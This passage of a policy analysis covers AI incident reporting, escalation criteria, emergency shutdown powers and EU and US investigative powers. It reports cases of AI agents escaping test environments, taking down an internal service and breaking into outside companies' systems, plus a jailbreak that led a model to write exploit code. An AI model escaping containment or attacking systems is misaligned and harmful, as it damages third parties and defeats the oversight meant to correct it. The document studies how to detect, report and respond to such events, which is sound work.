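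The restriction loses most of this advantage if a report can still help investigators find other proof. If filing raises the chance that they find independent proof from 10% to 40%, the penalty needed for the $200 million failure rises from $50 million to $650 million. The meaning of "independently" could therefore decide whether the bill works.

The same model also supports the case against protection. If the penalty for not reporting is $2 billion and the chance of discovery is 10%, the developer would report the larger failure even without protection, at a cost of $205 million. A use restriction cuts its expected cost to $25 million, so a $50 million safeguard that would have prevented the failure is no longer worth buying for the developer. Victims also lose evidence they would otherwise have had.

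If the penalty is only $60 million, a developer whose report can be used against it stays silent and expects to pay $26 million. If the report can't be used against it, the developer reports and expects to pay $25 million. Protection therefore hardly changes the developer's incentive to prevent failures, and the authorities learn about the failure. Protecting reports is worthwhile only when the company would otherwise have stayed silent.

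For AI, the value of protecting a report depends mostly on who else can see the event. Hugging Face found the July intrusion itself and had the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. Outsiders had far less chance of discovering the agent activity that OpenAI's staff saw in May. Barring the use of a report against the company that filed it makes most sense for that kind of near miss, where no victim needs the evidence. For harm to outsiders, the FAA's approach is better. It gives no protection for accidents, recklessness or late reports, and it requires the company to fix the problem.

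When discovery is very unlikely, even full protection isn't enough to give a company a financial reason to report. At a 1% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million. Inspections, audits and employees who speak up can raise that chance. The model also covers only money, and some companies will report because they think it right or because they expect to deal with the same regulator for years.

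### Publishing the reports

The crash of Flight 514 is the best argument for publishing these reports. Only one airline knew about the trap on the approach to Dulles. AI developers run similar tests on similar models, so a published report on how one company's agents escaped could help other developers check their own barriers. If the report stays in a government file, those developers depend on an official to notice the connection and warn them.

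Publication also lets outsiders check the regulator. In the Southwest case, Congress and the public learned how an FAA office was handling disclosures only after two of its inspectors became whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues base their advice to California on the principle of "trust but verify", but outsiders can't verify much if reports are confidential. The AI Incident Reporting Act would not require a public summary, but the Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee heads within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of receiving a supplemental report.

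Publishing a detailed report can help attackers. If it explains how an agent got out of its test environment, they can try the same method on companies that have not fixed the flaw. This security risk is a good reason to withhold details, and sometimes to delay publication, but it doesn't justify hiding that an incident occurred. The EU's reporting fields would be easy to divide this way. The AI Office could publish the dates, the harm, the model and the developer's response, and withhold the part of the root cause analysis that gives the inputs used and the safeguards that failed.

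Companies also object that reports contain trade secrets, such as how they build and test models. Competitors could learn from these, but a warning about a hazard rarely has to include them. A company could mark the passages it considers secret and give reasons, and the regulator would decide whether they qualify. If the company decided, it could label an embarrassing fact a trade secret.

A harder objection is that publication makes reports less candid. The FAA keeps company disclosures confidential because releasing them "would inhibit the voluntary provision" of information, according to the order quoted in Shackelford's *FAA will not disclose information from the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program*. Most AI reporting duties are compulsory, so developers could not lawfully stop filing, but they could put less in each report. Denmark found a workable compromise after its reports fell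 by half. It keeps individual reports confidential but publishes annual summaries with an analysis and the actions taken in response, according to a conference paper published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

AI regulators can publish summaries of incident reports, as NASA does, but they can't offer the same anonymity. NASA receives thousands of reports a month, so it can publish a summary without revealing which pilot filed the report. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a summary of July's events would identify OpenAI even with every name removed. A plaintiff could then argue that the published summary was obtained independently of the report, and use it in court. Congress could prevent this by extending the use restriction to any summary the Secretary publishes, while leaving plaintiffs free to gather their own evidence about the incident.

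## Sorting reports and responding to an emergency

After a developer reports a serious incident involving a high-risk system, the EU AI Act gives the national market surveillance authority seven days to take appropriate measures. Article 73 also requires the authority to notify the European Commission immediately, even if it has taken no action. In that week, officials have to check the report, rate the incident's severity, refer it to any other agency that should act, and warn companies that could suffer the same failure. They may also have to decide whether to restrict the system before anyone knows what caused the incident.

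### Eight criteria for sorting incidents

The most detailed proposal for making these decisions comes from Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They compared SB 53, the AI Act and the code of practice with incident rules in health, finance, cybersecurity and other fields. Their framework is meant to decide when an incident needs an international response, but most of its questions would suit any AI oversight body. An official works through them in order:

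1. **Was AI a cause?** The official records high, medium or low confidence. A doubtful case stays in the process while others look for evidence.
2. **Is the system in scope?** Some laws exclude military or national security uses. The framework proposes no exclusions.
3. **Does the incident need immediate escalation?** It does if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also does if a dangerous model's weights have left the developer's control without confirmed containment, or if the developer cannot confirm that it is able to stop the system.
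4. **Is it part of a pattern?** If earlier incidents had the same root cause, the official judges their combined harm.
5. **How severe is the harm?** The official rates each type of harm from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") leads to escalation.
6. **Is it spreading across borders?** Confirmed harm in two or more countries leads to escalation, as does continuing spread that only another country can stop.
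7. **Does permanent damage in one country affect others?** If so, the official escalates even when the incident itself has ended.
8. **Was it a near miss?** The official issues an alert if severe harm was narrowly avoided and other developers or countries could have the same problem.

An alert shares information or offers help without mobilising an international response. If none of the criteria applies, the official takes no international action. The framework leaves out intent because officials can rarely establish it at this stage, and the World Health Organization's test for reporting disease outbreaks does not include it either.

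The third criterion is the main improvement on laws that apply only after harm occurs. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but cannot see what the thief does with them. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that no single organisation can see the whole path from the theft to the harm, and that there is little time to intervene.

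The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have produced an alert. The third criterion would not have applied, because OpenAI was able to shut the models down once it had linked the attack to its own agents. The agents took a limited amount of data, well short of severe harm. Confirmed harm in a second country would have led to escalation, but the authorities may not have known whether there was any. In November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic where their incidents had affected the EU.

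An official applying the fourth criterion might have missed the warning signs before the attack. The criterion links incidents with a shared technical cause only if they happen within about 30 days of each other. The limit is about 60 days for similar uses of different systems and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. OpenAI's staff saw an agent using the message board in late May, more than 30 days before the agents took down an internal service on 4 July, so an official using the shortest limit would have treated the two events separately. EU rules for computer failures at financial firms set a limit of six months, which seems better for AI while reports are few.

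### What ten test cases revealed

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented cases and on variations of each.

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert |
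| Chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | No action |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | No action |
| OpenAI did not tell police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | No action |
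| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI had a clear role, and poorly on psychological harm and sexualised images. Both of those cases reached only level 3 for severity, because the scale defines level 4 mainly by tangible damage. They reached level 3 in several categories at once, but the scale has no way to combine categories. It also rated harm to children the same as harm to adults. According to the paper's detailed account of the tests, both cases escalated only because the harm crossed borders, but elsewhere the paper credits the severity rating with catching the Grok images.

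Another inconsistency is that the test dismissed the military case under a military exclusion, although the framework excludes no field. That case probably involved the worst harm of the ten.

In the Moltbook case, security researchers took less than three minutes to access about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software log in to accounts. The measured harm was low because they reported the flaw before criminals were known to have used it, and only the near-miss criterion reflected how much harm the flaw could have caused.

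The framework dismissed the Tumbler Ridge school shooting because AI had not caused the attack, and it treated OpenAI's detection of the attacker's account as a missed chance to warn the police. That makes sense for an international response, but a national body should refer such a report to the police before asking whether AI was a cause.

These tests show where officials would struggle to apply the criteria. The researchers chose only ten cases and made the judgements themselves, so the tests don't measure how often the criteria would sort ordinary reports correctly.

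### Criteria that depend on definitions and data

Gomez and colleagues mainly find that criteria can't work without agreed definitions and the right data. For example, there is no agreed way to measure psychological harm from chatbots, so the severity scale has no suitable level for it and officials have no threshold to apply.

The criteria also depend on each other, because an official who misses a pattern will rate the severity of one small incident instead of the combined harm. A developer can usually recognise repeated failures of its own model, but only a central body with reports from several developers could notice that unrelated models had started failing in the same way.

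Even combined reports from developers wouldn't reveal everything. In the Russian cases, intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found the campaign, while the developers' systems showed no sign of it. An AI oversight body would need contacts in these groups before a crisis.

Developers usually see the first signs of danger but not the harm that follows, which hospitals and police may see without knowing that a model contributed to it. Gomez and colleagues see this as a reason for mandatory reporting, since developers hold the early evidence and have the least incentive to share it.

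### Harm that builds up slowly

OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This does not mean that ChatGPT caused their condition. But if it contributes to some cases, the harm has no clear beginning or end, already crosses borders, and would justify escalation every week under the sixth criterion.

Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring such harm the way banks monitor fraud. Regulators and developers would first agree on what to measure, then track it continuously to establish a normal rate. An alarm would go off if the rate jumped, kept rising over a set period or crossed a fixed limit.

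Suppose a chatbot has 700 million weekly users and an update raises the share showing these signs from 0.07% to 0.09%, which is another 140,000 people a week. No single conversation would reveal the change, but continuous monitoring could detect it within days and prompt the developer to reverse the update while it investigated.

The normal rate could itself be unacceptable, and a company that measures only changes from it might stop trying to reduce it. Developers now choose their own measures and limits. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for signs that its model had distorted users' beliefs, values or actions. It found severe forms in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations and mild forms in about one in 50 to 70. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies measure different things in different units. A regulator would need to set common measures, a maximum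 rate and a limit on increases.

### Emergency powers in the EU

Once officials decide that an incident is urgent, they need legal authority to act. For general-purpose models, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand safety fixes or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Lawfare describes this power as the last stage of a sequence, after requests for information and then an evaluation of the model. Before using this power, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer offers there legally binding.

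The dialogue is optional, so the Office could move quickly, but Article 93 has no separate emergency procedure. Under the article, the Office can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious grounds for concern. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall doesn't mention an evaluation. On a literal reading, the Office could therefore withdraw a model sooner than it could order a safety fix, though a court would probably expect it to consider the milder measure first.

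Withdrawing a model would have done little in July, because the main research model was never on the market. The Office would have had to order changes to OpenAI's testing instead, which the Act may not cover.

For AI systems, national authorities use a procedure based on EU product safety law. Under Article 79, an authority evaluates a system it has reason to believe endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach of the Act, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. It then informs the Commission and the other member states, and the measure stands if none of them objects within three months.

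Authorities can already use this procedure to stop prohibited practices. They will have much less to enforce against high-risk systems until December 2027, because they cannot find a breach of rules that do not yet apply.

### The House "kill switch" bill

Two days after OpenAI's public disclosure in July, Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced a bill to create emergency powers in the United States (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want developers of the most advanced systems to keep the technical ability to cut off users, suspend risky uses and shut a model down completely.

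The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls if a system could cause catastrophic harm. It would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. Depending on the threat, the department could reduce a model's abilities, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down. A company that ignored a shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

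The bill would generally cover systems developed with over $100 million of computing power by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the department and preserve records, including the model's weights and data on its activity. Without the preservation rule, a rushed shutdown could destroy evidence that investigators need.

The range of measures is the bill's best feature, because officials who can only shut down a model may hesitate too long or do more damage than necessary. But the bill would add to the confusion about who is in charge. Moran's other bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would send reports to the Secretary of Commerce. If Congress passed both, Commerce could receive the first warning while another department held the power to act on it.

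### How the US government withdrew two models in June 2026

The Commerce Department had already forced a shutdown a month earlier, without a law written for the purpose. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against hacking.

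At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. It threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

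The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control office, inform a company that particular exports need a licence. Officials can send such an "is informed" letter privately, without first writing a general rule. According to Just Security, they have used similar letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

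The procedure was fast because it left out most checks. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic later gave its account of the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the same tasks. Many found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

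These results suggest that the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. They come from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, but the company also reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, considered both the original and the improved safeguards extremely strong.

The department relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June, it let organisations on an approved list use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter saying that Lutnick had assessed the "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place. On 30 June, a second letter ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Fable returned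 worldwide the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also made promises to the government that went far beyond fixing the reported problem: earlier access to new models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

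### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises several doubts about the order's legality. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. The order covered almost every foreigner, and the letter did not identify any military intelligence use.

A more basic question is whether Anthropic exported anything. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users send prompts and receive answers, but never see the model's weights or code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

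The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting huge numbers of its answers and training their own model on them. Anthropic has itself warned about this practice. But the rules on software weaken the argument, because giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run doesn't count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Legion Legaltech, a company that sued on 23 June, also argues that access to a model is not a release of technology.

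Even if the order was legal, it followed no published standard for when a model is too dangerous. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called it "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his broader argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Members of Congress asked about the order's wider consequences in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office.

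The order also put pressure on other developers. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and the administration reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, although the president's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any licensing requirement. The administration reportedly completed its "voluntary framework" for new models in August but refused to publish it.

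The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it is concerned that nobody outside the government can tell. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, so observers had reason to suspect a political motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes the same point and calls the decision "entirely arbitrary". The secrecy makes both the accusation and any defence against it hard to test.

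### Rating a jailbreak before acting on it

An agreed way to rate jailbreaks would have helped both sides in June. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could learn it.

The Amazon technique shows why the first question, whether a jailbreak provides new abilities, matters most. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. That is easy to do and probably easy to discover, so the technique could score highly on two of the four questions. But if every older model can do the same thing, the jailbreak adds hardly any danger. A simple average of the four scores would hide this, so it would be better to assess abilities first and use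 the other answers only if the jailbreak provides new ones.

Developers benefit from ratings that keep their models on sale, so they shouldn't make the final decision on the rating scale. CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute could test a reported jailbreak on several public models and publish the comparison.

### What a shutdown can reach

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled access to the models. Other cases would be harder.

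| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The developer | Files and accounts that agents used elsewhere |
| Cloud companies' services | The developer and the cloud companies | Customers' systems that depend on the model |
| Unknown computers with stolen weights | The owner or host of each computer, once someone finds it | Every copy that nobody has found |
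| Any computer, because the weights are public | Nobody can stop every copy | Every copy that people have already downloaded |

The kill switch bill would help most with the first two. If weights are stolen, officials would have to search through hosting companies, possibly in several countries. If the weights are public, officials can ask websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model, but they can't recall downloaded copies. Export controls are also weaker for public weights, because the rules exempt software that is already widely available. Protecting likely targets may be more useful, for example by repairing the software flaws the model can exploit.

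Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four stages: stopping the harmful activity, regaining control of the system, repairing the technical damage and repairing the damage to society. For each stage, responders estimate the share of damage that is permanent, from 0 to 1, and use the worst plausible figure until they know more. If nobody can regain control, the framework counts everything after that as fully irreversible. Shutting down one copy of a stolen model might therefore stop the harmful activity locally, while regaining control of the model remained impossible.

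Some incidents could also spread faster than officials can meet. In one experiment that Gomez and colleagues cite, a single manipulated image could compromise up to a million connected AI agents as each passed it on. Stock exchanges face a similar problem with automated trading and suspend trading automatically when prices move too far. Developers could set comparable limits on agents, such as cutting off their network access when they contact an unusual number of outside computers. Such an automatic limit would have suited OpenAI's July tests, where any internet connection was already a sign of failure.

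### Who leads, and whom to call

In the summer of 2026, several agencies in the United States could have led the response to an AI emergency, but none was clearly in charge. The Commerce Department had used export controls, the proposed kill switch would belong to Homeland Security, and California's reports went to its emergency services office. A plan should name one lead agency for each type of emergency and specify when another takes over. For instance, Commerce might lead on a jailbreak and Homeland Security on an attack against power stations.

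Definitions can help with the handover. The Future Society, a non-profit, distinguishes between incidents that responders can contain, emergencies that need immediate government intervention, and crises that cause large-scale harm, often in several countries. Its *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) connects this work with "red lines", limits that AI must never cross. With red lines, officials would know in advance which events demand a response, and they would learn from incident records whether those limits were in the right place.

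China has adopted a similar approach, matching the response to the danger. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) quotes a government white paper that promises "tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for new security risks.

An emergency plan also needs up-to-date contact details. In July, a list of security contacts at every large developer and hosting company would have let Hugging Face ask each developer whether the agents were its own. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that governments have similar contacts with each other. If an incident seems to involve another country, officials should use an existing technical channel to exchange limited evidence before they publicly blame anyone. Chatham House adds that governments should draft agreements in advance for particular kinds of crisis, because writing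 one during the crisis would take too long.

Exercises would show whether these arrangements work. One could give participants what OpenAI knew on 4 July and have them decide whom to tell. Another could begin with stolen model weights running in three countries. The organisers should include a false alarm, so that officials also practise deciding not to act. Such preparation remains uncommon. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found particularly clear gaps in emergency response, reviews after incidents and cross-border exercises.

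### Guarding against a wrongful shutdown

Emergency powers can do serious damage when officials are wrong. By Anthropic's account, Fable had hundreds of millions of users, and the June order also took Mythos away from organisations using it to defend their computers. On the published evidence, a narrower response would have been enough.

Waiting for proof can be worse, however, when the harm is permanent. Gomez and colleagues apply the idea from environmental economics that avoiding an irreversible step has extra value while the risk is still being studied. They therefore rate an uncertain incident as severe until evidence justifies a lower rating. This reasoning supports a short suspension, which officials can reverse, but it doesn't justify keeping the suspension once the evidence is available.

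Suppose, using invented figures, that a jailbreak has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage over the next three days, and that suspending the model costs $30 million a day. A three-day suspension costs $90 million and prevents $100 million in expected damage. If tests then show that the chance is only 0.01%, another three days would still cost $90 million but prevent only $1 million in expected damage.

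Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". If the order had expired after three days unless officials renewed it with new evidence, the department would have had to test the jailbreak promptly. The most important check was whether other models could do the same thing, and that did not need 18 days. Anthropic had said on the day the order arrived that other models could do it.

Companies also need to know the reasons for an order so they can challenge it or fix the problem. Anthropic initially received only verbal evidence about the jailbreak. Officials may have to keep technical details from the public, but they can give them to the developer. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that governments cite a specific risk to justify keeping information secret and review that decision later.

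EU product safety law already lets authorities act quickly in an emergency while still giving the company a hearing. A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a vote by Congress to overturn the order. Court review is necessary but may not be enough, because any developer that needs the government's approval for its next model has a reason to comply and negotiate instead of suing. Anthropic did so, while another company sued. Automatic expiry and a published technical assessment would protect developers that aren't in a position to sue, as well as their customers.

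Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models, provided the law sets a transparent process based on technical facts. The law should also require the mildest measure that would work. In June, a filter for one technique eventually solved the problem. The department could have asked for that first and imposed a full suspension only if Anthropic refused or the filter failed.

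## Legal powers to obtain documents, testimony and access to models

An AI oversight body needs evidence before it can fine a developer or order a lasting fix. The developer holds most of this evidence, including the agents' logs, staff messages, test results and the model itself. Developers share some of it voluntarily. When they refuse, or when the oversight body suspects something is missing, it has to rely on its legal powers to obtain the evidence.

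The EU AI Office can demand access to a model, including its weights. It cannot make anyone answer questions in person, whereas American authorities can question executives under oath. The laws that authorize American subpoenas don't mention testing a model.

### Informal dialogue

The AI Office prefers to start with a technical compliance dialogue, which requires no incident or formal decision and lets the developer choose what to share. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes plans to continue and, if anything, intensify these talks after the formal powers began in August 2026.

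Developers have voluntarily offered access to models and shared information about incidents. KFGO, an American radio station, reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to a report carried by Euronext, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before telling the public.

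But officials can't tell how complete a voluntary account is. A developer also risks no fine if it declines to answer a question in these talks.

### Requests for information under Article 91

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can formally request information from a developer of general-purpose models, and the developer must supply it. The request can cover the technical documentation that the EU AI Act already requires the developer to keep, the records of its risk assessments if its model poses systemic risk, and any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach or wait for an incident before making a request.

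The Office's scientific panel of independent experts can ask it to make a request if the panel gives good reasons. National authorities can also ask the Office to obtain information for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The Act sets no standard deadline. A developer's lawyers may write the answer, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is false or incomplete.

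Article 101 of the Act, which governs fines on these developers, sets a single ceiling of 3% of turnover or €15 million, including for ignoring a request. Lawfare gives a lower maximum for ignoring a request, 1% or €7.5 million. Those figures match the Act's penalty for misleading national authorities, which may explain the difference.

Article 91 applies only to the company that developed the model. The Office could not use it to question CrowdStrike, which helped OpenAI investigate the July attack, or a cloud company with useful logs. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can also request information from other businesses that are likely to know about a suspected breach.

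Article 91 also does not require a developer to preserve evidence. OpenAI stopped using its main research model on 25 July. If it had then deleted the weights, nobody could have tested the model that did most of the damage. The code of practice requires developers to keep incident records for five years, but investigators cannot test a model using only records of what it did.

### Evaluations under Article 92

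According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can also test a model itself when the information it obtained by request is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. It can do the same to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. In either case it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but the Board has no veto.

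The developer must then provide access to the model, including its source code, through an interface for sending prompts or by other technical means. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also set a minimum connection speed, since a slow connection could make it impossible to test hundreds of agents at once. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

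The Commission can require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could learn which prompts the evaluators used and train the model to respond well to those prompts without making it any safer.

An evaluation could have shown how well GPT-5.6 Sol breaks out of a test environment. Evaluators with access to the hosting infrastructure might also have found weak barriers. But they could not have learned from the model why OpenAI's tests resumed after the agents took down an internal service on 4 July, because the evidence for that is in messages between staff and in what they remember.

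Finding qualified evaluators may be the harder problem. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but must consider any contracts they had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. The organisations that know most about testing these models have often worked with the companies that make them. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators as even thinner than the Office's own staff. The unit that supervises the most capable models has 36 people. Lawfare cites a recommendation by the non-profit Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

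### No power to enter offices or compel interviews

Neither article lets the AI Office search a developer's premises or summon its employees, and the implementing regulation doesn't add these powers.

Under the Digital Services Act, Commission officials can enter a large platform's offices, copy its records and ask staff to explain how its algorithms work. However, they can conduct formal interviews only with the witness's consent.

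The AI Office may have a way around this gap for finished products. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the Act gives the Office further powers when the same company makes both an AI system and its underlying model. In the original text, these were the powers of a market surveillance authority, which under EU product law include unannounced inspections. These powers could help with a product such as ChatGPT, but they would be much harder to use for a research model that no customer has seen.

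The missing right of entry probably matters less than it seems, because OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in California, where European officials could not carry out a search on their own authority. The lack of interviews is a bigger handicap. A written question goes to a legal department, which has weeks to draft an answer. An investigator who can interview staff could ask the engineer who saw the message board in May whom they told, and then question that person too.

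### The developer's procedural rights

Under Article 94, developers of general-purpose models have the procedural rights in EU product safety law, including reasons for a measure, information on how to challenge it and, usually, ten working days to respond (*Article 94*). It is unclear whether they must also have this chance to respond before a decision that demands access to a model. A developer that wanted to delay such a decision by two weeks could argue that they must.

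The implementing regulation gives the developer stronger rights once the Commission moves toward a fine. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The developer can then see the evidence, but only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file. A developer that is only answering a request for information has no right to see what else the Commission knows. This helps investigators, because a developer that doesn't know what they have found takes a greater risk if it leaves something out.

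The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention this power, and Article 93 has no emergency procedure. Lawmakers authorised the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, so a developer could argue in court that a power to block a model exceeds this authority.

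### The AI Office's first requests

Accounts of the AI Office's first requests differ, mostly because they describe different letters. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. It gives their title as "Simple request for information" and adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

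On 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security. Virkkunen said it did not ask others because it had already been in close contact with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

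This explains why accounts give different numbers of recipients. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, but only some had to answer the security questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dated the requests to 1 September. That date is almost certainly wrong, because Euractiv and Borak reported on them six days earlier.

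The security questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said in a later speech that the questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The title "Simple request" probably comes from EU competition law, where a company can decline to answer such a request but faces a fine if it answers falsely. If it declines, the Commission can issue a binding decision and fine it if it still refuses. Euractiv describes the same two steps for AI developers, although Article 101 would let the Commission fine a company for ignoring any Article 91 request.

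The Commission did not name recipients until October. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that Virkkunen then told a group of news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. Two days later, Euronews disclosed that the Commission was investigating the two American companies over their agents' attacks. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the material insufficient.

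The questions about the attacks themselves are harder to date. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission sent them in October and wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. Uuk describes additional questions in November, which also covered the changes each company had made since the incidents, as well as reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The two accounts may refer to the same letters or to two rounds of questions. Neither matches the August requests, which covered security practices in general.

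The sources also disagree about whether this is an investigation. Euronews called it one in October, but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The spokesperson is formally right, because the Commission has not opened the proceedings that can lead to a fine. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open them in December or January.

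Both companies have answered the Commission, but it has not published their answers, and neither company immediately replied to Bloomberg's questions. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They argue that the EU must be able to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The first requests have this weakness, since the Office has received each company's account of its own security but has not yet used its power to check it.

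### California's subpoenas to OpenAI

California's attorney general can subpoena documents and testimony before filing a lawsuit. If the recipient refuses, the attorney general can ask a court to order compliance. After the July attack, the office sent subpoenas to OpenAI and did not get what it wanted.

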